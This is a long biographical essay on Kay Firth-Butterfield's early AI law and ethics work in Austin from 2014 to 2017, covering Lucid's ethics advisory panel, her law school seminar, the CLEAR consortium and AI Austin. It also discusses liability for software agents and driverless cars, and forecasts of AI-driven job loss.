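# Kay Firth-Butterfield's early work on AI law and ethics in Austin, 2014 to 2017

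## From the English bar to an AI company's ethics panel, 2008 to 2016

Kay Firth-Butterfield is an English barrister and former part-time judge who now advises companies and governments on artificial intelligence (AI). She built this second career in Austin, Texas, between 2014 and 2017. There she ran an ethics panel at a small AI company, Lucid, taught a course on AI at the University of Texas law school, helped to found a university consortium on AI and led a civic group, AI Austin. In 2017 she joined the World Economic Forum to lead its work on AI. The evidence for the Austin years is limited to event notices, a few press reports, biographies copied from one another and interviews she gave long afterwards, so a fair part of the story rests on her own memory.

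### The route from family law

Kay Firth-Butterfield left the English bar by choice. England lets likely judges try the work part-time before either side commits, and in a 2020 podcast interview with Ransbotham and Khodabandeh she recalled that she did not want to end her career as a judge. In *Tech Corner*, a conversation with Rhys Taylor for family lawyers, she explained her move to Texas by saying that her mother-in-law is Texan, that the family already had a home in Austin and that she found a professorship there. London Futurists, a discussion group that hosted her in August 2015, dated the move to 2008.

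In Texas she taught about human rights and human trafficking, worked with victims and helped the government with laws against trafficking. She also earned two more degrees, in international law and international relations.

Firth-Butterfield became interested in AI through a February 2011 TIME cover story by Lev Grossman, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", about the ideas of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil forecasts a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence so far exceeds human intelligence that nobody can predict what follows. MIT Libraries (2011), summarizing his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gave his dates as 2029 for reverse engineering the human brain and 2045 for the singularity. Firth-Butterfield bought the book. She told Taylor that the question that held her interest was whether people would abuse humanoid robots if they existed, which was a natural question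 for someone writing about slavery.

Firth-Butterfield ended her book on human trafficking with a chapter on relations between people and machines, as she told the audience at a TIME award ceremony in 2024. Sources differ on when she wrote it. *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, a biography from the University of Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society, dates the book to 2011. A library record for her *Human trafficking and human rights* gives 2014, which may be the date of a second edition. According to Kaleh's magazine profile, *Kay Firth-Butterfield leads the responsible AI movement*, she was still working on the chapter when the Lucid job came along in 2014. She could therefore have written the chapter three years before her first post in AI, or only shortly before it.

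### Three sources of rules

By 2014 Firth-Butterfield had worked with judges and legislatures. Both can set rules for a new technology, as can the companies that make it.

Judges make common law by deciding actual disputes. A court gives reasons for its decision, and later courts follow those reasons in similar cases, a practice lawyers call precedent. Courts can apply this method to technology nobody foresaw. If a new machine injures someone, a judge can reason from older cases about boilers or motor cars. The drawback is that a court can't rule until someone has been injured and has sued.

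Through legislation, a parliament sets general rules in advance that bind everyone. This can prevent harm, but the process is slow, and the rules may suit an outdated version of the technology. Under self-regulation, a company or an industry sets its own rules. This is quick, and the people writing the rules understand the product, but the standing objection is that they also lose money when they enforce them.

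Firth-Butterfield has tended to treat self-regulation as unavoidable. She told Ransbotham and Khodabandeh in 2020 that AI seemed "less susceptible to regulation" than other things. In January 2026, in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, she said there was still no significant regulation, especially in the United States, so companies had to govern themselves while courts handled negligence cases. The later remark is too strong, since the European Union has its AI Act and she herself had said in 2025, in the IAPP's *People planet the golden thread for AI governance pioneer Kay Firth-Butterfield*, that about a third of US states had some AI legislation. In 2014, though, hardly any law dealt with AI by name, and she entered the field through a company.

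### Lucid and its software

On a ten-hour flight from Heathrow to Austin in 2014, Firth-Butterfield happened to meet Michael Stewart, the head of Lucid, who was already thinking about AI ethics. He offered her a job as they got off the plane. London Futurists dated her appointment to October of that year.

Lucid's business was selling Cyc (the name comes from "encyclopedia"), a system that the computer scientist Doug Lenat had begun in 1984 after leaving Stanford. Lenat planned to write down human common sense by hand, in a form that a computer could use. Most of it is too obvious for an encyclopedia. For example, an apple falls if you let go of it, and an apple is not bigger than a person (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). A reasoning program then uses rules of logic to draw conclusions from these statements. Stewart said in a talk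 at the University of Texas in February 2016 that Lenat had expected the job to take 60 years (Airhart, *Austin CEO talks about artificial intelligence*, 2016).

Machine learning systems, by contrast, learn from examples instead of following rules that people have written. Programmers feed the system many examples, such as medical scans with and without a tumour, and it adjusts a mass of internal numbers until its answers match them. It can become very accurate, but what it has learned is spread across those numbers, and a person who reads them learns little about why a particular scan got its answer. Such a system is usually called a black box, because people, often including its makers, cannot readily follow how it gets from data to answer. By 2016 machine learning dominated the field, and MIT Technology Review called Lucid's approach "quite an old-fashioned" one.

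Lucid promoted Cyc on its ability to give reasons for its answers. In a lecture at Cambridge in January 2016, Firth-Butterfield described a "logic chain" that came with each answer and let people check it, according to Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World* (2016). The Cleveland Clinic used the system to find patients for clinical trials. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the software was supposed to return candidates and the reasons for choosing them. In Xconomy's *Austin's Lucid Aims to Make Artificial Intelligence More Human*, Lucid claimed that the system searched 5 million patient records at 10,000 times the speed of older methods.

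A system's reasons can be readable and still be weak. Lucid was also working with banks, and its system flagged one possible case of insider dealing because an old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. An accused trader could find that step and fairly answer that sharing a row of desks several years ago proves very little, which would not be possible with a black box.

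Lenat's larger bet has gone badly. He told MIT Technology Review that programs that excel at chess and Go were very different from programs that could hold long conversations relevant to human life, and he thought machine learning would stay flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. Systems trained on text now hold such conversations. In Poughia's *Conversations with Trailblazing Women* (2025), Firth-Butterfield described them as building "really complex answers" by predicting one word after another. She also complained that they make things up, so people still want answers they can check, even though Cyc lost to these systems. Cycorp, an Austin firm, still sells Cyc for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains.

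### The Ethics Advisory Panel

An ethics advisory panel is a group that a company appoints to advise it on the ethical problems its products might cause. Members are often outsiders with other jobs, and the company can ignore their advice unless it has promised otherwise. Stewart argued for appointing a panel early, telling Xconomy that a company that hopes to be ethical in ten years should be "obsessed early". The argument against such panels is that they can be what Ransbotham called "ethics theater", a superficial measure that lets a company say it has dealt with ethics. To judge whether a panel was more than that, one needs to know who sat on it, whom it answered to, and whether the company changed anything because of it.

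Xconomy listed Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark for the ethics panel. Later accounts add Derek Jinks, who taught with Firth-Butterfield at the University of Texas. The plan was for about twelve members: AI researchers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers, with representatives of groups that AI would affect, such as children.

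The panel was slow to fill up. Elektor reported that it had five active members at the time of the Cambridge lecture, fifteen months after Firth-Butterfield's appointment. The university's notice for that lecture, *Lucid AI's Ethics Advisory Panel* (2016), described her as "in the process of creating" the panel, but the version on the website of her hosts, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, omitted those words. In October 2015, Havens had written in *The importance of human innovation in A.I. ethics*, an article for the news site Mashable, that the panel was already functioning. Both descriptions can be true, since five people can give advice, but a statement that Lucid had an ethics panel "in 2014" is best read as meaning that it had one chief officer who planned to create a panel.

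According to London Futurists, the panel's charter had it guide Lucid's board by pointing out ways AI could help humanity, doing its own research on ethics and keeping up links with like-minded organisations. Those tasks did not include stopping a bad product. Havens described a stronger role, saying that the panel oversaw both the company and its customers and that someone from Firth-Butterfield's office sat on every core product team.

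Lucid also gave the panel some independence, at least on paper. The panel had its own budget, and its chief officer reported to the chairman of the board instead of the chief executive. This makes sense when different people hold those jobs, because a chief executive has sales to make and a chairman is there partly to oversee the chief executive. But Stewart held both jobs in 2015, when London Futurists and Havens each introduced him as founder, chairman and CEO. Unless the company had found another chairman by the time Firth-Butterfield explained the arrangement in Cambridge, the reporting line Elektor described did not make the panel's chief officer independent of the chief executive.

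The panel probably had some influence over Lucid's decisions but no control over them. The closest thing to evidence that it changed a decision is Firth-Butterfield's remark to Havens that the panel would advise Lucid's leadership on key decisions. She gave two examples: the company's recent signing of the "LAWS letter", a 2015 open letter against lethal autonomous weapons, and the uses to which customers put its software. Signing was a small commitment for Lucid, since the customers it talked about were hospitals, banks and a forestry agency. Control over customers' uses would have been a real power, but none of these reports names a customer Lucid turned away or a product it altered. Firth-Butterfield's later memories of the period also suggest that she had no veto. She told Kaleh that she had continually had to make the case for her work to business leaders and board members, and that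 people had left her out of meetings.

### The claim to be first

Nearly all biographies of Firth-Butterfield describe her as the world's first chief AI ethics officer, starting in 2014. The World Economic Forum's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* and the OECD's page of the same name both use the phrase. This description conflates two claims, one about the panel and one about the job.

Lucid's ethics panel may not have been the first at an AI company. Google had promised an ethics board when it bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, about nine months before Lucid appointed anyone. When Havens asked about the board in 2015, Google's press office confirmed that nothing public had come of it. Elektor sensibly wrote only that Lucid "may be the first" commercial AI company with such a panel. CXOTalk's biography from about 2016, *Kay Firth-Butterfield, University of Texas, Austin*, makes the narrower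 and more plausible claim that hers was the only "public facing" ethics panel of an AI company.

The title "chief AI ethics officer" doesn't seem to have been in use while she held the job. London Futurists, Havens, the Cambridge notice and CXOTalk all call her chief officer of the panel, as does another biography from those years, EU Agenda's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*. In the 2020 podcast, she recalled Stewart offering her a post as "chief AI ethics officer" as they left the plane. That doesn't quite fit with what she said five years later in Poughia's interview, "I had to come up with a name". The number of biographies that repeat the claim is weak evidence for it, since the wording hardly varies and none of them explains how anyone checked. One speaker agency's page, *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, calls her the "first C-Suite appointee in AI Ethics" and says her law degree is from Cambridge, while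 other accounts say Sussex.

Still, the job was real. London Futurists described it in 2015, while she was doing it. None of these sources names anyone who held a comparable post earlier, so the IAPP's "first-known" is about right for the work, if not for the title. By January 2017 her introductions no longer mentioned Lucid. The Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview* presented her that month as executive director of AI Austin and an adjunct professor of law at the University of Texas.

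## The law school seminar and the university consortium, 2016 and 2017

Firth-Butterfield taught a seminar on AI at the University of Texas School of Law in the spring terms of 2016 and 2017. She was still running the Lucid panel when she first taught it. The school's listings for both years include the topics and assigned books.

### The seminar

The seminar was a three-credit elective for students past their first year, according to Texas Law's spring 2016 listing, *Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. Students met on Tuesday evenings for just under two hours and wrote a paper at the end.

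The seminar covered much more than AI. Students were to discuss privacy, legal personhood for robots, superintelligence, criminal and civil liability, driverless cars, drones and lethal autonomous weapons. They were also to discuss synthetic biology, cloning, prosthetics, job loss and the "singularity", the idea that had first drawn Firth-Butterfield to AI. Two of the four set books were about the law of robots and autonomous software, one was a collection on robot ethics, and one was a textbook on bioethics and the law.

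The listing described the law in these areas as "either non-existent or nascent" and offered plenty of chances to think about how to adapt existing law. This description overstated the gap, because judges already had contract law, the law of accidents and several decades of cases about robots.

By spring 2017 the Texas Law course had become a "writing seminar" titled *Law and Policy of AI and Other Emerging Technologies*. Most of the topics stayed, but the new description left out international law and the general topic of regulation, which in 2016 had included companies' internal governance and self-regulation. Leaving out regulation is a little odd, since Firth-Butterfield had just spent two years on a company's internal governance. But the 2017 description is much shorter, and she may well have gone on teaching both topics.

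She replaced all four books with Jerry Kaplan's *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know*, an introduction for general readers, and *Robot Law*, a collection edited by the law professor Ryan Calo and others. The seminar still covered cloning and synthetic biology but no longer had a textbook on them.

The 2016 listing also raised the possibility of a student law journal, "if the decision is made to create one", which would be the first in the field. Students started a journal that year, but it was probably not the one Firth-Butterfield had in mind. Texas Law's *Journal of Law and Technology at Texas* gives 2016 as the journal's founding date and lists its scope as all technology law, from e-commerce to telecommunications. The student newspaper, The Daily Texan, credits the journal to Alex Shahrestani, who arrived at the law school in 2015, found that "no one knew anything about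 technology law" and began with eight people. The second volume came out in March 2019, with articles on construction drones, catfishing and payments in virtual-reality games, according to UT Austin News' *UT Student-Run Journal Explores Intersection of Technology and Law* (2019). None of these accounts mentions Firth-Butterfield or her seminar.

### Software as a legal agent

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property and go to court. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the set book in 2016, Samir Chopra and Laurence White came to the idea of giving it to software through the everyday problem of programs that buy and sell things.

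In a hypothetical case, a restaurant owner sets a program to keep olive oil in stock and pay no more than $30 a can. At three in the morning, it orders 40 cans at $28 each from a wholesaler, whose sales software accepts the order. A contract normally needs two parties to agree, and the owner was asleep, so it isn't obvious why she should have to pay.

One answer is that the program is her tool, like a fax machine, so whatever it sends counts as a message from her. This works for the 40 cans. But if the program misreads a web page and orders 4,000 cans at $280 each, that order is also her message under this view, and she owes more than $1 million unless she can use one of contract law's exceptions for mistakes.

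Chopra and White proposed that the law treat the program as her agent. A legal agent acts for another person, the principal, as a buyer does for a shop, and can bind the principal only within the limits of the agent's authority. Authority is actual when the principal has granted it, and apparent when the principal's conduct has led outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent has it.

The 40 cans are within the program's actual authority, so the owner has to pay for them. If the program mistakenly pays $32, she is probably still bound by the purchase, because she used the program to buy oil and the wholesaler could not have known about her limit. She would not have to pay for the 4,000 cans, because no wholesaler could reasonably believe a restaurant had authorised such an order.

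Chopra and White argued that software could be an agent without being a person. One objection is that human agents agree to act for someone and can be sued by the principal if they exceed their authority, while a program can't agree to anything and has no money. Chopra and White replied that an agent does not need full legal capacity. The law lets a minor make a binding purchase for an employer even where the minor could escape a similar contract of their own, and Roman slaves traded for their masters without being legal persons. Legislators could go further and make software a legal person for practical reasons, as they did with companies. To deal with the lack of money, Ugo Pagallo's *The Law of Robots* (2013), also on the 2016 list, looked to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with and that limited what the master could lose.

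The agency theory may not add much. By 2016 most US states, including Texas, had adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knows about it, so the order for 40 cans was already legally valid. The remaining question was who should bear the loss when a program goes wrong, and agency law answers it more neatly than the tool view does. But courts could reach much the same result without agency law, because a seller usually can't enforce an order that it must have realised was a mistake.

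### Injury by a driverless car

Driverless cars raise a harder question, because the injured person never agreed to deal with the machine. Pagallo's book covered torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation, as well as crimes and contracts. Suppose a driverless car turns into a cyclist and breaks her leg. Under American law, her two main options are to sue for negligence, which concerns how someone behaved, or for product liability, which concerns the condition of the product they sold.

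To win in negligence she has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person, that this caused the accident, and that she suffered harm. In an ordinary crash she might point to a driver who was looking at his phone. Here the only person in the car was a passenger, who did nothing careless, so she has to look for carelessness among the engineers. Perhaps they released the software without testing it on cyclists at dusk. If they tested it properly and the car still did something nobody expected, she may well lose, because negligence generally covers only the kinds of harm a careful person could have foreseen.

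The law professor Jack Balkin addressed this difficulty in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He called the behaviour of AI systems "emergent", meaning that people may not be able to predict it, and listed how to divide responsibility among humans as the first problem such systems create for law.

Product liability looks easier for the cyclist because, in principle, she has to prove that the car was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If a factory worker fitted a camera badly on this one car, that is a manufacturing defect, and the company pays however careful it was. A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger, such as the car being unsafe in snow.

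The more likely cause is software that every car of that model runs, which makes the fault a design defect. Texas law requires her to prove that a safer alternative design was feasible, so she would need an expert to show that different software would probably have prevented her injury without making the car much less useful. If the software is a black box, the expert may have no faulty rule to point to, and a claim that should be simpler than negligence can be as difficult and expensive to prove. The law therefore existed in 2016, but it was unclear whether an injured person could afford to use it.

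### The consortium

Firth-Butterfield's other project at the university was the Consortium on Law and Ethics of A.I. and Robotics (CLEAR), a programme of the university's Robert Strauss Center for International Security and Law. The Strauss Center describes CLEAR's purpose as bringing together leaders from universities, industry and government to improve understanding of the challenges posed by sophisticated robots and "strong artificial intelligence", which usually means AI with the general abilities of a human.

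Biographies disagree about the consortium's name. Those from the World Forum for Ethics in Business (WFEB) and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence call it the Consortium for Law and Policy, while CXOTalk used both "Law and Policy" and "Law and Ethics" on one page. "Law and Ethics" is almost certainly right. The Strauss Center uses it, Firth-Butterfield used it in CXOTalk's *AI*, an interview from late 2016, and the initials spell CLEAR only if "Ethics" is included.

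The sources differ on who founded CLEAR. In that interview Firth-Butterfield called herself "founder", while the biographies call her a co-founder and name nobody else. According to the Strauss Center's description of the programme, the centre itself launched it. In May 2017 the centre's newsletter, *Spring Highlights* (2017), listed the law professor Derek Jinks as CLEAR's director and Firth-Butterfield as a "key faculty member" for its AI work. Jinks is the obvious candidate for the other founder, but none of these sources confirms it.

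The date CLEAR began is uncertain too. WFEB's biography describes her as teaching the consortium's "first course", which would mean that CLEAR existed by spring 2016. Neither course listing mentions CLEAR, however, and the biography for her Cambridge lecture that January, CSER's *Lucid AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, mentions the course but not the consortium. CLEAR appears in EU Agenda's biography for a summit in November 2016, and a later biography for CogX, a London technology festival, describes her as teaching the course "for the Consortium". The seminar may have come first, with the consortium claiming it afterwards.

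At the law school, Firth-Butterfield was an adjunct professor, the usual American title for a part-time teacher. Her title at the Strauss Center varies by source. She calls herself a "Distinguished Scholar", WFEB calls her a "Senior Fellow and Distinguished Scholar", and the Leverhulme Centre calls her a "Fellow". All of these seem to be titles of affiliation, and none of the sources mentions a permanent post on the law faculty. The professorship she found when she moved to Austin was probably at another institution, since The Daily Texan's *UT senior research fellow awarded TIME100 Impact Award* (2024) reports that she started out at St. Edward's University.

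### Calo's talk and other events

The best-documented AI event at the centre in these years was a talk by Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington, on 22 March 2016. CLEAR does not seem to have hosted it, since both Texas Law's *Events Calendar* (2016) and the centre's own account, *Robots in American Law* (2016), name the Strauss Center as host and do not mention the consortium. The talk was at lunchtime on a Tuesday, the day the seminar met, so Firth-Butterfield's students could have attended a few hours before class.

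Calo had studied hundreds of American cases that mention robots, some from as early as the 1940s and 1950s. In one group, judges had to decide whether a robot could stand in for a person. The game-show host Vanna White objected to a Samsung commercial that featured a robot version of her, and importers argued over whether toy robots qualified for the lower tariff on dolls. A tax case was about whether the mechanical band at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants counted as performers, and the judges decided that it did not. Other cases concerned whether a robot could extend a person's reach. In some of these, a team had found a shipwreck with a robotic submarine and wanted to claim it without anyone having gone down there. Courts worked out a four-part test for this, which they called "telepossession".

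There was therefore more robot law in 2016 than the seminar's listing suggested, though Calo didn't think all of it was good. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*, judges tended to assume that a robot can act "only as exactly directed". Calo (2016) blamed faulty ideas about robots for questionable and contradictory rulings in *Robots in American Law*, the paper behind the talk. The same assumption makes it natural to call a shopping program a mere tool. It also causes problems for the shipwreck test, because newer submarines explore the seabed without detailed instructions from an operator.

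Microsoft does not have to pay when a software glitch destroys someone's data, but Calo thought courts might treat harm to "bones, not bits" differently, as when a driverless car hurts somebody. A week earlier, in Robohub's *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (2016), he had written that courts would have to decide whether anyone should be held responsible for robot behaviour that no one intended or foresaw. Even so, he told the Austin audience that the law would adapt, through court decisions and the federal agencies for road safety and aviation, and that the benefits of robots would far outweigh the harm. He also wanted a Federal Robotics Commission to link policymakers with scientists.

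Two other events date from Firth-Butterfield's last months in Austin. On 11 March 2017 the centre ran a session on the ethics of designing autonomous systems at South by Southwest, the city's annual festival. She and Jinks spoke alongside John Havens and Konstantinos Karachalios of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional and technical standards body. Havens, who had written about the Lucid panel for Mashable, ran an IEEE initiative on AI ethics of which Firth-Butterfield was vice-chair. The centre's newsletter also announced a closed meeting of that initiative at the university on 5 and 6 June to revise *Ethically Aligned Design*, the initiative's guidance for engineers. The newsletter presented both as Strauss Center events and mentioned CLEAR only in Jinks's title.

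The events on CLEAR's own page all came later. One was a March 2022 panel with live drones, called "Lawyers, Coders, and the Quest for Ethical AI", according to *Upcoming Strauss Center events* (2022). Another was a week with the Forum on how governments buy AI, held no earlier than July 2020. CLEAR therefore looks more like a heading for the Strauss Center's AI work than an organisation with its own programme, at least while Firth-Butterfield was there.

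### AI law at the school since 2024

In 2024 the law school presented AI law as a new subject. Matthew Murrell, who teaches legal research and writing there, hoped for 20 students in his seminar on the law of AI and got 64, according to Texas Law's *AI Law Courses Introduced*. Much of the seminar concerns what generative AI means for copyright, privacy and control over one's own likeness. Murrell also asks who is responsible for torts and crimes when AI is involved, as Firth-Butterfield did in 2016.

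The school traces the course to conversations between Murrell and its dean, Bobby Chesney, and does not mention Firth-Butterfield's seminar. Chesney was director of the Strauss Center in 2017, and Adam Klein, the center's director when the school announced the new courses, was to teach the other one, on AI and national security, in spring 2025. These connections are too slight to show that the new courses grew out of her seminar.

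Students can now study the subject in stages. The listing for Texas Law's *AI Innovation, Law, and Policy* (2025), which Kevin Frazier taught in spring 2026, advised students to take another course on AI or emerging technology first. Students prepared for four weeks, worked on current policy disputes, and then wrote 20 to 25 pages advising a client, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a technology company, on a real problem. Frazier told Seeligson (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules*, that he wants policy that "embraces AI innovation" and does not slow AI down to the speed of existing law.

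The university also gives students Claude, ChatGPT and other AI systems, and the law school runs a separate training programme in AI skills. In June 2026 Chesney warned staff that AI could stop students learning essential skills and asked for more Socratic questioning, in which a teacher presses students to defend their answers aloud. He called class time the only setting where a professor can be certain that a student is learning without AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026).

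## AI Austin and the case for responsible design, 2016 to 2017

Around October 2016, Firth-Butterfield left Lucid to become executive director of AI Austin, a new group that promoted ethical uses of AI. She told CXOTalk that November that she had moved "in the last month" and described the group as a collaboration between universities, industry, government, a medical school and others. It would work from Austin but have "a very global outreach program".

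### The founders and their plans

The public launch came some months later, probably in about March 2017. Shah covered it for Xconomy that day in *Austin Innovators Form Group to Promote Ethical Use of AI Tools*. Her article is undated, but its post number is shortly before that of the site's *TX Roundup*, which mentions a funding deal that O'Halloran (2017) dated to 17 April in *Austin tech collectively raises more than $92M in April*.

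Shah named three leaders of AI Austin: Tom Meredith, a former chief financial officer of Dell who chaired the investment firm Meritage Capital; Manoj Saxena, who had run IBM's Watson business; and Michael Stewart, Firth-Butterfield's former boss at Lucid. City officials and the University of Texas were partners. The group planned to support healthcare projects, legal and ethical frameworks for AI, social justice projects such as "smart city" programmes, and retraining for workers whose jobs AI would change. The World Forum for Ethics in Business' *Dr. Kay Firth-Butterfield*, a biography from the period, calls AI Austin a non-profit and lists healthcare, education and ethical governance, but not social justice.

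Firth-Butterfield also told Shah that the group wanted to make Austin "the hub of the AI community". At the city's South by Southwest (SXSW) festival a year earlier, *Can Austin Rule the AI World?* (2016) had promised to explain why AI companies in central Texas already thought Austin was the hub. AI Austin was thus promoting a local industry as well as ethics. A reputation for trustworthy AI might bring customers to Austin, but a group with both aims has a reason to be lenient with local companies.

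There is little sign of what AI Austin did after announcing itself. Saxena and Meredith were due to discuss its mission at the 2017 SXSW festival, on a panel called *The Next Four Years of AI*. In January 2017 Firth-Butterfield told the Future of Life Institute that she was looking at "practical use cases in our community", but none of these accounts names a hospital, school or city department that worked with the group. AI Austin may have done more than the press noticed, but on this evidence it did little beyond launching and making plans while Firth-Butterfield was there.

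Two of AI Austin's leaders were in the AI business. Stewart's company, Lucid, sold Cyc, while Saxena chaired an Austin AI startup, CognitiveScale, and ran a fund that invested in young machine-learning companies. This had one advantage, since the head of a company can immediately refuse a bad use of its product. In August 2018 Stewart gave Shah two examples, in *Austin Group Joins Other Tech Efforts to Promote Responsible AI Use*. If Lucid modelled a bank's employees to predict insider dealing, it could also model their spouses, who might influence them. It could also help a bank prevent robberies by building a risk profile of everyone who drove into the car park, including whether the bank had just foreclosed on them. Stewart thought this would probably work, but he said the answer to both was no.

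Those are better examples of restraint than any known from Lucid's ethics panel, though we have only Stewart's word for them and he named no bank. They also show the weakness of the arrangement, because nobody outside Lucid could have checked them. AI Austin would have been badly placed to criticise a company whose chief executive was one of its leaders. Saxena saw a role for regulators. But his first aim for responsible AI, in Xconomy's *More Than a Tool, A.I. Must Be Used With Society in Mind* (2018), was a good outcome for both business and society, and he did not say which should take priority if they conflict.

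### Responsible design

Firth-Butterfield brought the idea of "responsible design" to the group. She told CXOTalk that at Lucid she had argued for thinking about responsibility from the first idea for a product through to how it is sold and used. She said AI was a young industry but needed to be mature about its products. At AI Austin she intended to work with companies that use AI as well as those that make it.

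This goes further than product liability law, which is concerned with defects at the time of sale. Responsible design starts before a product is built and continues after it is sold. A company planning a robot to look after old people, a use Firth-Butterfield raised in the interview, would first ask whether the residents of a care home want it. It would then test the robot around frail people who move unpredictably, and it would not tell care homes that the robot can replace the night nurse. After the sale, it would find out how the homes were using the robot. If a home still sends the night nurse away, it ought to answer for that decision, which is a good reason to include users among those responsible.

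Firth-Butterfield's view that users as well as makers have duties has held up well, but she did not say how to divide responsibility when the two blame each other, which is most of the difficulty. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this by setting separate duties for companies that provide an AI system and organisations that deploy one.

David Bray, the other guest on the programme, was chief information officer of the US Federal Communications Commission, though he was speaking for himself. He supported responsible design but pointed out that people always find uses that nobody planned. The terrorists who attacked Mumbai in 2008 used web searches, GPS and social media, and Bray knew of no engineer who could have stopped the attackers by designing those tools differently.

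Firth-Butterfield agreed. She said there have been bad actors with every technology since somebody first picked up a rock and hit another person with it. Companies could make their products as safe as possible, teach people to use them properly and try to stay ahead of those who would abuse them, she said, though she admitted that this sounded "like a cop-out answer".

Firth-Butterfield's reply to Bray was a bit of a cop-out, and her own theory offered a better one. Bray's examples were all general-purpose tools. GPS satellites broadcast the same signal to everyone, so their designers can do very little to stop terrorists from using it. Many AI products have a much narrower purpose, and their makers can foresee the likely abuses, as Stewart did with the car park. Responsible design also continues after the sale. A company that failed to foresee a misuse can still notice it, and then change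 the product or drop the customer. That is fairly easy with software that runs on the company's own computers and nearly impossible with a program that anyone can download and keep. Bray's objection shows that good design is not enough to prevent harm, but Firth-Butterfield had not claimed that it was.

Bray suggested letting people say what they will accept from AI. One person might want a driverless car and a robot carer in retirement, while another might want to live off the grid. He turned this into a variant of the Golden Rule: "Do unto others as they will permit you to do unto them." The rule works for a retired person choosing a carer, but not for a pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with someone else's driverless car.

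He also wanted as many people as possible to have access to AI, and praised OpenAI, then a young non-profit, for working towards that. OpenAI has since kept its strongest models closed, citing misuse as one reason. Giving people wide access to AI while controlling misuse is harder than either guest suggested.

### Jobs and the industrial revolution

Firth-Butterfield expected AI to cost many people their jobs. She worried for them and feared they would turn against a technology she thought humanity needed for its hardest problems. She told CXOTalk that, according to studies from the Oxford Martin School and Bank of America, 47% and "I think 52%" of current American jobs "will go to automation" in the next 15 or 20 years.

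The Oxford study actually found that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk, meaning a probability of more than 70% that the work could be automated, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with the help of machine-learning researchers, judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much each required skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion.

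That is an estimate of what machines could do, and Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would disappear. An employer may find the machine too expensive, or use it for part of a job and keep the worker for the rest. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for the second possibility by looking at the tasks that individual workers do, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and put the American share at only 9%.

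So far, events are closer to the cautious reading. More Americans have jobs in 2026 than in 2016. White-collar hiring has been weak, perhaps partly because of AI, but far fewer than half of all jobs have disappeared. Firth-Butterfield's forecast hasn't failed yet, because it runs until some time between 2031 and 2036 and AI can do far more than it could when she made it. But employment would have to change enormously in the next five to ten years for the forecast to come true.

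Her argument depends on how quickly people lose their jobs and how different their new jobs must be, not on the 47%. Bray had compared AI to the car, which was worth having even though it put grooms out of work. Firth-Butterfield answered that a groom could go from brushing horses to polishing cars, because both are manual work. Going from manual work to writing software is a much bigger step.

She also distrusted the comforting comparison with the industrial revolution. She said she had a background in history and that the revolution "hurt a great deal of people over a long period" before life improved. Research by the economic historian Robert Allen supports her. He has shown that output per worker in Britain rose much faster than wages from the late eighteenth century until about 1840. Better wages came too late to help workers such as the hand-loom weavers who had lost their living by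 1820.

Her evidence that AI would change society faster than the industrial revolution did was poor. She cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that society was changing ten times faster than in the industrial revolution and at 300 times the scale, or roughly 3,000 times the impact. The last figure multiplies a speed by a size, so it doesn't mean much. McKinsey also counted the growth of cities, ageing populations and global trade, not only technology, so its estimate is weak evidence about AI. The worry about speed is still reasonable, since a company can install new software far more quickly than it can build a cotton mill.

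Firth-Butterfield proposed retraining displaced workers, with AI helping to teach them the skills for new jobs. Bray agreed that society owed them this help, and added that people need a purpose as well as an income. Firth-Butterfield conceded that nobody knew what the future jobs would be, which makes it hard to know what to train people for. Her example of coding illustrates the problem, because writing software has since become one of the things AI does best, and a factory worker who learned to code after 2016 may now be competing with AI again.

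Her colleagues at AI Austin were more optimistic. According to the description of Saxena and Meredith's SXSW panel, AI would replace many jobs but create a range of "new collar jobs" within four years, in designing, building, testing and managing AI systems, much as the web had created new work in the late 1990s. The description also said businesses should retrain their workers. The comparison with the web is close to the kind of historical comparison that Firth-Butterfield distrusted, and it leaves open whether the people who lose the old jobs are the ones who get the new ones.

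### The Asilomar interview

In January 2017 Firth-Butterfield attended a conference at Asilomar, California, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which she signed. She told the institute that she wanted to put such discussions to practical use through engineering standards at the IEEE and through AI Austin's work in the city.

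One principle is that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. Firth-Butterfield said that AI could instead widen the gaps between rich and poor countries, and between the haves and have-nots within a country, which she called "unacceptable". This extends her argument about jobs, because retraining helps only those who can get it and then find work. The principle doesn't include a method of sharing, such as taxes, public ownership or cheap access to AI, and she doesn't suggest one. People who agree on the principle can disagree completely about the method.

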